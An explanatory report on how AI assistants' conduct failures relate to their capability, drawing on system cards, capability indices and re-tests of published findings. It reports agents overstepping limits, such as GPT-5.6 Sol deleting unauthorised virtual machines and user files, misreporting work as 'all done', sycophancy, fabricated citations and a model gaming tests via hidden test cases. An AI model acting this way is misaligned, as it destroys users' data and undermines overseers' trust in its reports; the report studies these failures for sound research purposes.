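# Model capability and conversational behaviour failures in human-AI collaboration

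## Competence, conduct and how one might affect the other

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model that people direct in ordinary language. Many assistants now also work as agents, using tools to edit files, run commands and search the web while the user does something else. Assistants have become much more accurate. Yet one that can debug a large program may still guess at an unclear request when a single question would have settled it, drop an instruction from earlier in the conversation, praise weak work, or misreport what it did. These failures may reflect limited competence and disappear as models improve, or they may be a separate problem with its own causes. Deciding between these explanations requires a careful definition of competence.

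### One request, two ways to fail

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up the data folder" of a survey project. The folder holds raw exports, some scripts, a dozen temporary files that a crashed program left behind, and three spreadsheets with "old" in their names. The spreadsheets contain corrections that the user typed in by hand and saved nowhere else.

In a clumsy run, the agent writes a deletion command whose faulty file pattern matches nothing. It then sorts the scripts into subfolders, which breaks the links between them. After twenty minutes it tells the user that the folder is worse than before, lists every file it moved and offers to put them back. In a tidy run, the agent deletes the temporary files and the three spreadsheets, arranges the rest in labelled subfolders, confirms that the scripts still work and reports "all done". Every command did what the agent intended. An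 automatic checker that looked for leftover clutter and working scripts would give the tidy run full marks, but the user would discover weeks later that the spreadsheets had been deleted.

The clumsy run lacks capability, meaning what a model can do when someone states the task in full and scores only the result. The tidy run fails in conduct, meaning how a model behaves towards the person it works with, which covers asking, listening, disagreeing, reporting and staying within what the user authorised. A conversational failure is a lapse of conduct that harms the user's goal or misleads the user, whether or not the final output is correct. The tidy run contains two, the unauthorised deletion and the report that left it out. If the spreadsheets had been worthless, deleting them would have done no harm, but "all done" would still have misled the user about the folder. Grounding is the work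 two speakers do to establish that they understand each other, such as asking, confirming and repairing. The agent skipped it, when asking whether the user still needed the old spreadsheets would have been enough.

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, OpenAI warns that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did something similar when OpenAI simulated its deployment on internal traffic. A user had authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines, numbers 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find those names where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and later acknowledged that unsaved work might be lost. After the model's release, an incident monitor entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases*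 (OECD, 2026), recorded reports of it deleting users' files and entire databases without consent.

### How developers train assistants and score them

Training has two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. The lower the probability it gave to what actually came next, the more its internal numbers are adjusted. The resulting model can continue a text in any style but has no settled habit of helping, and it might respond to a request to clean a folder by writing three more requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show the model sample conversations, reward responses that people (or models imitating people) rate higher, which is called preference training, and reward success on tasks that a program can check. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) reports that the company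 trained its coding model codex-1 on real programming tasks by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), so that it would write code in a human style, follow instructions precisely and run tests repeatedly until they passed. The same training run therefore shaped both the model's capability and its conduct.

This overlap complicates any comparison between model generations. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its successive base models predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, read them as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, the same stage of training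 made the models more capable and shaped their conduct, and a newer model may behave better or worse because of either change. Post-training also rewards some abilities better than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes programming and mathematics as natural targets for reinforcement learning because a program can verify the answers, and cautions that progress on tasks without such a check may not have sped up as much. For example, a test can show that the survey scripts run, but establishing that the old spreadsheets were rubbish requires the user.

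Two measures now summarise capability. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so the index combines many, using models that took several of the same tests to work out how hard each test is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method calculates capability and difficulty together: a model ranks as more capable if it scores well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark ranks as harder if capable models score badly on it. The zero point and units are arbitrary. In a discussion of the index's launch, Epoch AI said it had set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable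 5.2 had reached a record 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it days later. The 24-point gap between GPT-5 and the current frontier is therefore somewhat larger than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The nonprofit evaluator METR measures capability in human working time. As it sets out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR pays skilled professionals to do a task, times them, and then has an AI agent attempt the same task in six separate runs. It fits a curve to the agent's results over the whole collection. In simplified form the curve is

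p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, b sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. The horizon measures difficulty and does not say how long the agent runs. It also hides a good deal of unevenness: GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and wavered on the rest. The best public models stood at about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 20, put them at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

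Both gauges track capability in the narrow sense. METR's long-running task set consists of self-contained, well-specified problems with success criteria that a program can apply. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Lee (2026) adds in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real office work it is often unclear what needs doing. The November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, although the newest models had moved from clearly below METR's bar to the borderline. But judgement about research is not the same as conduct towards a user. A model could rise from 130 to 174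 on the index, and from one hour to 27 on the horizon, without any evidence of whether it had become more likely to ask about the spreadsheets.

### Trying to help and helping well

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) made an older version of the distinction in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. He calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns motive and leaves out knowledge and ability. His model is a human assistant who tries their best but may still misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect or be wrong about what the employer likes. Teaching the assistant more about the employer makes them a better assistant but, in Christiano's usage, no more aligned. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is aligned but mistaken. Christiano used the more specific name "intent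 alignment" for the same property in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

OpenAI (2025), by contrast, treats misunderstanding a task as a problem of goals. The April 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, illustrates the risk of "misaligned goals" with an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. A separate heading, execution errors, covers slips in a task that the assistant understood. For Christiano, a perfectly aligned assistant could delete the files because it understood too little. The concept of conduct avoids this dispute because it concerns behaviour. The agent in the tidy run failed its user whatever its motives were, and Christiano leaves open whether "motive" is even the right word for a language model.

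The harder objection is that competence and conduct overlap. It takes skill to notice that "clean up" has more than one meaning, to infer what a user wants, or to remember in the fortieth message what the user ruled out in the third. If good conduct consists of skills like these, then poor conduct is just a lack of social skill, and we would expect conduct to improve as a model's other capabilities do.

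Christiano's own treatment of when to ask shows how much of this to concede. An aligned assistant, he writes, should decide whether to ask about apples or oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. Put as arithmetic, with c for the assistant's confidence, L for the loss if it guesses wrong and k for the cost of asking, and assuming that the answer settles the matter, the assistant should ask when

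(1 − c) × L > k

Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure that the old spreadsheets are disposable, that losing them would set the user back two working days (960 minutes), and that the user would need a minute to answer a question. The expected loss from guessing is 48 minutes, so the agent should ask. At 99.95 per cent confidence the expected loss falls to about half a minute, so the question is no longer worth the interruption.

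To estimate c, L and k, an agent needs knowledge of the user, the files and its own reliability. That knowledge is part of its capability, but acting on the comparison is a separate matter. One agent may delete the spreadsheets because it was wrongly certain. Another may have every sign of doubt available and delete them anyway, because its training rewarded finishing tasks and never rewarded asking questions. Both treat the user the same way and cause the same loss, but only the first needs better judgement. The objection is right that conduct depends on skill, but it would settle the matter only if agents with the skill always used it, which has to be tested by experiment.

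Under the inequality, a model that understands its users better has less reason to ask questions, so a newer model that asks fewer may be better at guessing what users want, or it may be failing to ask when it should. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explicitly expects an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects, and the October 2025 version of the Model Spec advises clarifying questions where an action is sensitive to assumptions about what the user intends. Researchers cannot tell from the number of questions alone whether a model is asking in the right cases.

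### Four ways conduct could move with capability

If conversational failures come from missing skill, failure rates should fall towards zero as scores on the capabilities index rise. This should hold for models from several developers, including those that made no special effort to fix the failure in question. It should also hold in new conversations, because developers can train on published examples of a failure, and a newer model may then handle those examples correctly while still failing in similar ones.

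Failures could instead be independent of capability. Failure rates would then stay roughly flat from weak models to strong ones, and any variation would depend on the developer or the training recipe, so two models with the same index score might differ widely in how often they overstep. However, a flat rate could also result from two trends that cancel out. For example, a model might become better at spotting ambiguous requests while also becoming more inclined to proceed anyway.

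Some failures may become more common as models become more capable. A weak agent that cannot find virtual machine 1 stops and says so because it has no other idea, while a strong one can think of other things to try. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports a greater tendency than in GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent, including by taking actions the user had not asked for, though absolute rates remain low. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the card's figures for destructive behaviour in internal simulation as 0.019 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003 per cent for GPT-5.5, roughly a sixfold rise. It also quotes OpenAI's diagnosis that the model reads instructions too permissively and treats whatever nobody has clearly prohibited as allowed. These figures are evidence that a failure increased from one model to a more capable successor, but only weak evidence that capability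 caused the increase, because they compare just two models, the events are rare, and the training also changed.

Whether conduct appears to improve with capability also depends on whether lapses are counted per step or per task. Suppose an agent has a one in a thousand chance of overstepping at each step. The chance of at least one lapse is about 2 per cent over a 20-step task and about 63 per cent over a 1,000-step task. If a better model halves the risk per step but users now assign 1,000-step tasks instead of 20-step ones, the risk per task rises from 2 per cent to about 39 per cent. A study could truthfully report either the improvement per step or the deterioration per task. To show that failures grow with capability itself, researchers would have to find that the more capable model oversteps more often on the same task with the same permissions.

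Finally, failures may change form. An agent that no longer deletes spreadsheets may archive them where the user will never look, and an agent that has learned to ask may ask about folder names but not mention the deletions. This possibility is the easiest to miss because a fixed test for the old failure will show it disappearing. To establish it, people would have to read new conversations without a checklist from the previous generation, and find that the kinds of failure had changed without a matching fall in harm to users. Some of the new failures may be invisible failures, to which users don't overtly react, so complaints would not reveal them.

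Conversational failures need not all change in the same way as models become more capable. Forgetting an early instruction seems like something a better memory would fix. Overstepping may well respond differently, in which case an average over both would describe neither accurately.

### Telling a lapse of conduct from an inability

The simplest check is to tell the model to behave well and see whether it can. A researcher reruns the folder task with the added line "If anything about this request is unclear, ask before acting." If the agent now asks about the spreadsheets, it already had the ability but was not using it by default. A more specific instruction, such as "Check with me before deleting the old spreadsheets," proves little because it identifies the problem for the model. Even the general wording needs a control, which can be a second folder that contains only obvious junk. The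 agent shows that it can tell when a question is worth asking only if it asks about the first folder and not the second. Failure under instruction is harder to interpret, because a strong habit from training can override an instruction that the model is able to follow.

Another approach is to compare many models and check whether the failure tracks capability. If agents at 130 and at 174 on the Epoch index delete the spreadsheets equally often, a general shortage of ability is a poor explanation. The particular skill involved, such as guessing what a stranger values, may still not have improved along with the coding and mathematics that benchmarks can score. The capability measure can also be unreliable. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model so often reached correct answers by shortcuts, such as finding hidden test cases, that METR could not produce a clean score. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6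 Lands in Limbo* (2026) reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if the shortcuts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. A graph of misconduct against capability could therefore place this model at either of two distant points, and choosing between them requires a judgement about its conduct.

The most direct evidence comes from changing the training, or the harness (the software around an agent that gives it tools, instructions and a way to reach the user), and seeing whether behaviour changes while capability stays the same. OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its engineers had observed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. They therefore trained the agent alongside a model that simulated a user making conflicting edits, and rewarded the agent for leaving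 those edits alone. OpenAI also added prompting to the harness so that the agent would resolve conflicts with the user before continuing, and built a new evaluation to measure whether the model preserved the user's changes. These measures targeted a habit rather than coding skill, which fits the idea that the fault lay in conduct. However, a new release differs from its predecessor in many ways, and a strict test would compare two copies of the same model that differ only in the added training.

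The later repair of GPT-5.6 shows how hard it can be to separate skill from conduct in practice. According to OpenAI, some of the deletions happened when the model tried to redefine the system setting that points to the user's home directory, so as to use a temporary folder, and deleted the real home directory by mistake. That is a failure of skill, even if a more cautious agent might have asked before deleting anything. *OpenAI mitigates Codex file deletion issue caused by GPT-5.6 models* (2026) lists the fixes as an instruction to stop reusing such settings, stronger automated checks on high-risk deletion commands, and further reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. The instruction guards against this specific mistake. The checks can stop a deletion whatever its cause, but they don't change the model, while the extra training is meant to change what the model does unprompted.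 If deletions fall after all three fixes, users are safer, but finding out whether the model's conduct improved would mean introducing the fixes one at a time.

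## Fifty published findings tested again on newer models

Researchers have documented conversational failures since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Running the same tests on current models is one way to find out whether these failures fade as models improve. Queen and Zou (2026) did this at Stanford University for 50 widely cited findings in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. The findings extend beyond conversational behaviour to letter counting, cultural bias and long documents. They also include sycophancy, which means fitting an answer, judgement or praise to what the user seems to want instead of to the evidence.

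Papers about language models age quickly. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 research records, includes one whose newest tested model was about 287 days old at publication, although the journal had accepted the paper only three days earlier. The audit distinguishes a dated observation, such as a score that GPT-4o achieved in September 2024, from the present-tense claim that language models achieve that score. The observation stays true even if the claim no longer is. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) cites an April 2026 paper that tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain exam questions.

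### From an old result to a verdict

Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings. The original papers date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises coverage of the study in *Nature*. The 20 models, small and large, come from eight developers and were released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same set-up across these models and measured the effect again. They also made reproduction checks, which matter because a re-run that departs from the original experiment could miss a failure that is still there.

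The findings use different units, so Queen and Zou convert each result into a relative effect size, e. A value of 1 means that the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means that it is gone. For a finding that consists of a single failure rate, this amounts to

e = (rate in the newer model) / (rate in the original paper)

They then fit a trend line to the effect across model release dates and read off its value on September 30, 2026. They classify a claim as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains, and otherwise as weakened, persisting or strengthened. For each expired claim, they estimate how long after publication the trend line fell to one-fifth of the original effect.

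In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They searched for every work it cited and found that 55 per cent of the citations were fake. That rate corresponds to e = 1, which puts the expiry mark at 11 per cent. According to the AI vendor IntuitionLabs, the same study found a rate of 18 per cent for GPT-4, the stronger model at the time, which is about a third of the original effect (e = 0.33). When Queen and Zou sent the old prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely fabricated anything. The claim has expired, although some models still invent references.

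For example, a trend line that stood at 0.44 in July 2024 and fell by 0.02 a month would reach 0.2 in July 2025, so a finding published in July 2023 would have lasted two years. The panel contains no models from before July 2024, so any earlier crossing has to be extrapolated. The one-fifth rule can also class a serious problem as expired. A model that invents one reference in ten has an e of 0.18 and falls in the expired zone, yet its bibliography of 30 works would contain three invented references.

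### What faded and what grew

By September 2026, 22 of the 50 claims (44 per cent) had expired, 17 (34 per cent) had weakened, eight (16 per cent) had persisted and three (6 per cent) had strengthened. Queen and Zou group the claims by research area. The table instead sorts the examples they name by whether the failure mainly concerns capability or conduct, though the classification is a matter of judgement in several cases.

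| Verdict | Mainly capability | Mainly conduct | Mixed or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | Counting letters; arithmetic in other bases; finding facts in the middle of long texts | Abandoning a correct answer when challenged; leaking private details from meeting summaries | Fabricating citations; giving more non-answers in Arabic than in English; preferring AI-written abstracts |
| Weakened | The reversal curse; two-hop questions | Trouble with instructions over several turns | Inventing software package names; errors in niche subjects; social biases; judges' preference for longer answers; jailbreaks and prompt injection |
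| Strengthened | Uneven random numbers | Praise that follows the user's preference | Judges' preference for their own writing |

The reversal curse is the failure to work backwards from a fact. For example, a model can name an actor's mother but, given the mother's name, can't name her famous son. A two-hop question requires the model to combine two facts. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse, and prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads. Fabricated citations are hard to classify as a capability or behaviour failure, because not knowing a suitable reference is a gap in capability, but presenting an invented one as real misleads the user. A model could stop inventing references by knowing more, by searching, or by admitting that it has no reference, and only the last is purely a change in behaviour.

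The table gives some support to the idea that skill improves while conduct lags. The expired claims are mostly capability failures, and Queen and Zou describe those that persist or have strengthened as mostly about preferences and judgement. But six of the eleven claims about sycophancy and deception expired (55 per cent), compared with five of the nine about reasoning (56 per cent) and 37 per cent of the other 30. This is strong evidence that conduct sometimes improves, but eleven claims are too few to estimate the rate with any precision. Even if they were a random draw, a 95 per cent interval for the true share would run from about 23 to 83 per cent. Sycophancy and deception are also only part of conduct, and none of the findings in the table concerns whether an agent asks before it deletes something.

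Two forms of sycophancy moved in opposite directions. Newer models have largely stopped abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, but they tailor their praise to the user's preference more than before. Training may correct only the first fault because a program can check whether a model kept the right answer to a sum, but not whether it praised a poem too highly. The trends alone can't test this explanation.

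Models still have trouble with instructions over several turns, but less than before. This fits a separate comparison in The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, where the accuracy lost by spreading a task over several messages shrank from 39 to 33 per cent. One of the strengthened claims, about random numbers, does not involve the user. Root.cz's *AI si vždy z čísel mezi 1 a 10 vybere 7* describes a small trial in which all six available models, including GPT-6, picked 7 every time when asked for a number between 1 and 10.

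Claims also differ greatly in how long they hold. Queen and Zou report that most had either stopped holding or lost much of their effect within 15 months of publication. UA.News reports that the expired claims lasted about 16 months on average. That average leaves out the 28 claims that had not expired, so it understates how long a typical finding lasts. Models stopped overcomplicating simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the habit, but their disproportionate tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that about 60 per cent of the flaws were still noticeable two years after publication.

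### Release date and capability

Queen and Zou's trend lines use release dates, which are an imperfect stand-in for capability. A small model from 2026 may be weaker than a large one from 2025. Newer models also differ in their post-training, so a falling line can't show that greater capability removed the failure.

Two studies that compare models by capability are less encouraging. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes work by Jinming Yang and colleagues on 20 models that acted as judges. Greater capability did not reduce the judges' preference for their own output and sometimes increased it. This agrees with Queen and Zou's conclusion that self-preference has strengthened, and makes the increase harder to dismiss as a coincidence of when the models were released.

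The other study, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and compared what models judged to be true with what they told users in ordinary answers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 per cent of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers. The models made open questions sound partly studied and overstated what related papers had established. All six frontier systems had gaps of 30 to 90 percentage points between judgement and reporting. The failure was specific to unstudied questions. When Zyskind supplied papers that did answer a question, the models correctly identified it as studied in 88 to 100 per cent of ordinary answers.

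Across 22 models given identical papers, more capable models tended to judge more accurately but have larger reporting gaps. The safer reading is that reporting failed to keep up with judgement, not that better models reported less truthfully. If a model's judgement improves from 60 to 98 per cent while its plain reporting stays at 8, the gap grows from 52 points to 90, but the user is no worse informed. Zyskind also built answers in a fixed form from each model's own judgement and separate checks of the cited papers, which raised Astra's clear reporting from 8 to 95 per cent. So Astra already had most of the knowledge it needed to give a clear answer.

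### Famous findings and familiar prompts

Fifty widely cited findings are not a random sample of what researchers have found. A paper often becomes famous because one model failed badly, and other models may do better on the same test even without general progress. Less striking weaknesses can persist in newer models. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* reports a study by Mesut Cicek and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business papers and asked whether the research supported each one. Accuracy rose only from 76.5 per cent with ChatGPT-3.5 in mid-2024 to 80 per cent with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. Both models tended to confirm whatever statement they received, so accuracy on hypotheses that the research did not support was low, rising from 13.6 to 16.4 per cent. If the error rate on those hypotheses is the effect, e is about 0.97.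 The comparison spans only a year and ends with a small model.

Developers also tend to fix well-known failures. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson describes AI companies as busy "producing models that respond to observed problems". The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" circulated so widely that any developer could have trained on it. Reusing old prompts keeps the comparison with the original paper fair, but any of the eight developers could have read the paper and trained on its prompts. New words would test whether a model can count letters rather than recall an answer, and new conversations would similarly test for conduct failures.

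A trend line can also hide differences between models. If 18 of the 20 models showed no effect and two showed it at full strength, the average e would be 0.1. A finding with a flat trend line at that level would count as expired, even though anyone using one of those two models would see no improvement. People who use cheaper models may be more likely to be in this position. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* finds that hallucination rates in free and low-cost models are probably not improving in legal contexts.

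### Fabricated citations under other conditions

Studies with different prompts show that results on citations depend heavily on the request. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) reports that when a group of economists repeated their earlier economics prompts in spring 2025, even models with web access still fabricated citations. The GhostCite study, described in ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어*, had 13 models generate 375,440 citations across 40 fields of computer science. The share of fakes ranged from 14 per cent for DeepSeek to 95 per cent for Hunyuan. GPT-5's rate was 51 per cent, almost as high as GPT-3.5's in the 2023 study. Fabrication rose steeply for works dated to recent years and reached almost 99 per cent for 2025. A model that recalls well-known papers correctly may still make up references when asked for the latest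 work in a narrow field.

Search is another reason for the differences. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, concludes that specialised academic search tools almost never invent a reference, because they retrieve real papers before citing them. This solves the problem of invented references for the user, though the model inside the tool may be no better at flagging gaps in its knowledge than it would be on its own.

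Fabricated references have become more common in published papers. Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and counted as fabricated those whose titles they could not find in any of four major databases. They flagged 4,046 references from just over three years of papers. The rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first weeks of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), which also covered preprint servers, conservatively estimates 146,932 fabricated references for 2025 alone. Both audits found a sharp rise, though their counts differ widely.

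This rise is compatible with better models. If the newest models fabricated references at a fifth of the old rate, but ten times as many authors let a model write their references, the number of fakes would still double. Papers also take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, and many authors don't use the newest models. UA.News, citing *Nature*, reports that Topaz, commenting on Queen and Zou's study, attributes the increase to wider use of language models, including older ones.

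## Old requests to ChatGPT answered again by 2026 models

Queen and Zou re-ran tests that researchers had designed to expose particular faults, but people who use an assistant for their own purposes may run into different ones. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, therefore started from 100,000 conversations that people held with OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024, and labelled what went wrong in them. In the first version of the paper, they used a model to judge whether more capable models would fail in the same way, and it classed 94 per cent of the failures as likely to persist. For the revised version, they gave 2,000 of the old requests to four newer models, and the failure rate fell by more than three-quarters.

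### A million conversations with a free chatbot

The conversations come from a public collection that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildChat*. They put two free chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, and let anyone use them who agreed to have the conversation published. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. About 76 per cent of the conversations used GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker model, and about 59 per cent consisted of one request and one answer. In a sample of English conversations, 62 per cent of opening requests asked for help with writing and only 7 per cent were about programming.

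WildChat's users were not typical. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat use most resembled that of Copilot's heaviest users. Many WildChat conversations also use the same template, which asks ChatGPT to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. It went viral in 2023, and models at the time often responded with something that didn't match the user's specification. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) sampled a later and larger release of WildChat and found the template in 4,335 of 26,958 conversations. All of them dated from before October 2024, and they made up about a quarter of the sample from that period. A newer model that handled this template well could noticeably lower the overall failure rate without being better at anything else.

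For the study of invisible failures, Potts and Sudhof randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, after removing those in which the model refused immediately and those labelled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable in the dataset.

### Labelling in two stages

Potts and Sudhof split the detection of failures into two stages because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 disagreed too often when shown each conversation and asked directly whether it failed. In the first stage, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each go through a conversation turn by turn and tag small events, called signals. Fifty signals concern the assistant, such as acknowledging a correction or leaving out what the user asked for without saying so, and 13 concern the user, such as expressing frustration. In the second stage, a judge reads a short report of the tags, without seeing the conversation, and decides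 whether there was a failure and of what kind. The report notes where the three models agreed. Opus 4.6 supplied the final labels.

A failure is visible if the user openly reacts to it, invisible if the user does not, and mixed if the conversation contains both kinds. Invisible and mixed failures can also have one or more labels for the pattern they follow.

To check the method, Potts and Sudhof compared the labels that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave to 10,000 conversations. The two agreed on 94 per cent of the failure labels, against 86 per cent when they read the conversations directly. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, so the paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

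κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here, a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. The published figures imply an e of about 0.63, so agreement of 0.94 gives a kappa of 0.84, and agreement of 0.86 gives 0.62. For the patterns, kappa was 0.81 with the two-stage method and 0.52 without it.

In the second stage, both judges read the same report, which already combines the opinions of all three models. Their higher agreement shows that they draw the same conclusions from the same summary, but it is weak evidence that they would notice the same things in the conversation itself. The kappa of 0.62 is the better guide to that. When Potts and Sudhof gave the judges the conversation alongside the report, kappa for the failure labels dropped from 0.84 to 0.77. All these figures compare models with other models, but human judgements might not be a firm standard either. In Hicke and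 Tomlinson's study, two human annotators agreed on whether a user's task had been completed in only 62 per cent of cases, a kappa of 0.25.

### Failures that nobody complained about

The most common of the eight patterns is the walkaway, in which the user leaves without complaining and without getting what they wanted. For instance, a user asks for a script to rename holiday photos by date, receives half of one, and never writes again. In a silent mismatch, which is also very common, the assistant does a task well, but not the one the user meant. A landlord who wants to offer a tenant a new lease might ask for "a letter about the end of the lease" and get a polished notice to leave.

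The confidence trap is a wrong answer that the assistant gives without hedging and the user accepts. In a conversation that Potts and Sudhof reproduce, the user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019. ChatGPT named Baltimore, and when the user asked for numbers, it gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago. The user then asked which city had the most homicides, and ChatGPT named Chicago without mentioning its earlier answer. Because of that reversal, the conversation has a second label, unacknowledged contradiction.

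Three of the other patterns are drifting away from the request, repeating the same output despite corrections, and recovering only partly from an error. The last covers failures that fit no other pattern, and the judge used it for only 10 conversations.

Of the 100,000 conversations, 62,557 (63 per cent) contained a failure. The failures were invisible in 79 per cent of these, visible in 12 per cent and mixed in 9 per cent. A company that relied on complaints to find its assistant's failures would therefore miss about four in five.

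The 79 per cent partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63 per cent of them the user wrote only one message, so the conversation could not include an objection to the answer. Among conversations with more than one user message, half of the failures were still invisible. The judge may also have missed some complaints. In *WildFeedback* (2024), an earlier study that used WildChat, a GPT classifier found only 48 per cent of the cases in which human annotators saw dissatisfaction, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.54). Opus 4.6 is much better at reading conversations than the models of 2024, but if it missed a complaint, a visible failure would have been counted as invisible.

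How common each pattern is depends heavily on the labelling. For the first version of the paper, Potts and Sudhof used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a list of 28 signals. Drifting off the request was then the most common pattern, and they described the walkaway as not especially prevalent. In the revision, the walkaway is the most common. The share of invisible failures rose only from 78 to 79 per cent, so that figure seems more reliable than the ranking.

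### The first version's forecast

To find out whether a better model would still fail, Potts and Sudhof initially selected 1,044 failed conversations, with at least 100 for each pattern, and had Opus 4.6 judge them. For each conversation, Opus 4.6 first decided whether it had really failed. It then assessed separately whether the old model had lacked the necessary ability and whether its behaviour in the exchange had contributed. It also predicted whether the problem would persist in a substantially more capable model, and gave an overall classification.

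Opus 4.6 classed 58 per cent of the failures as primarily about interaction, 7 per cent as primarily about capability, and 33 per cent as both. It predicted that 94 per cent would persist, but rated nearly all of these "probably" rather than "definitely". The most common problem, found in 79 per cent of the failures, was that the old model answered when it should have pointed out an ambiguity or asked for missing information.

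In one case, a teacher asked for 75 words of directions for whoever was running the first meeting of a school's professional learning community. The old model wrote generic advice without asking about the grade level, the subject or the group's purpose, and it exceeded the word limit. Opus 4.6 classified the failure as entirely behavioural. That seems right for the missing questions, but exceeding a stated word limit looks more like a lack of capability.

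The judge's answers are also hard to reconcile. It attributed 20 per cent of the visible failures primarily to capability, yet expected 89 per cent of visible failures to persist. It therefore classed at least 9 per cent of them as both primarily due to capability and likely to persist in a much more capable model. Perhaps its predictions reflected the accompanying behaviour. In another case, a user asked whether a new employee in Stockholm would be entitled to parental leave, and the old model omitted a minimum period of employment. Potts and Sudhof comment that a future model might get the rule right and still give legal advice with too much confidence, but the user would be much better off with a correct answer.

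Potts and Sudhof acknowledged that the forecast was one model's opinion about a hypothetical, and suggested testing it on conversations with newer models.

### Two thousand requests, answered again

No public collections of conversations with the newest models existed, so for the revision Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 write new answers to the requests in 2,000 single-turn conversations from their sample. They left out longer conversations because a user's second message responds to the old model's answer, and they did not trust a simulated user to write a realistic replacement.

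The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent for the original answers to under 10 per cent for the 2026 models. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, and the mix of failure patterns looked similar.

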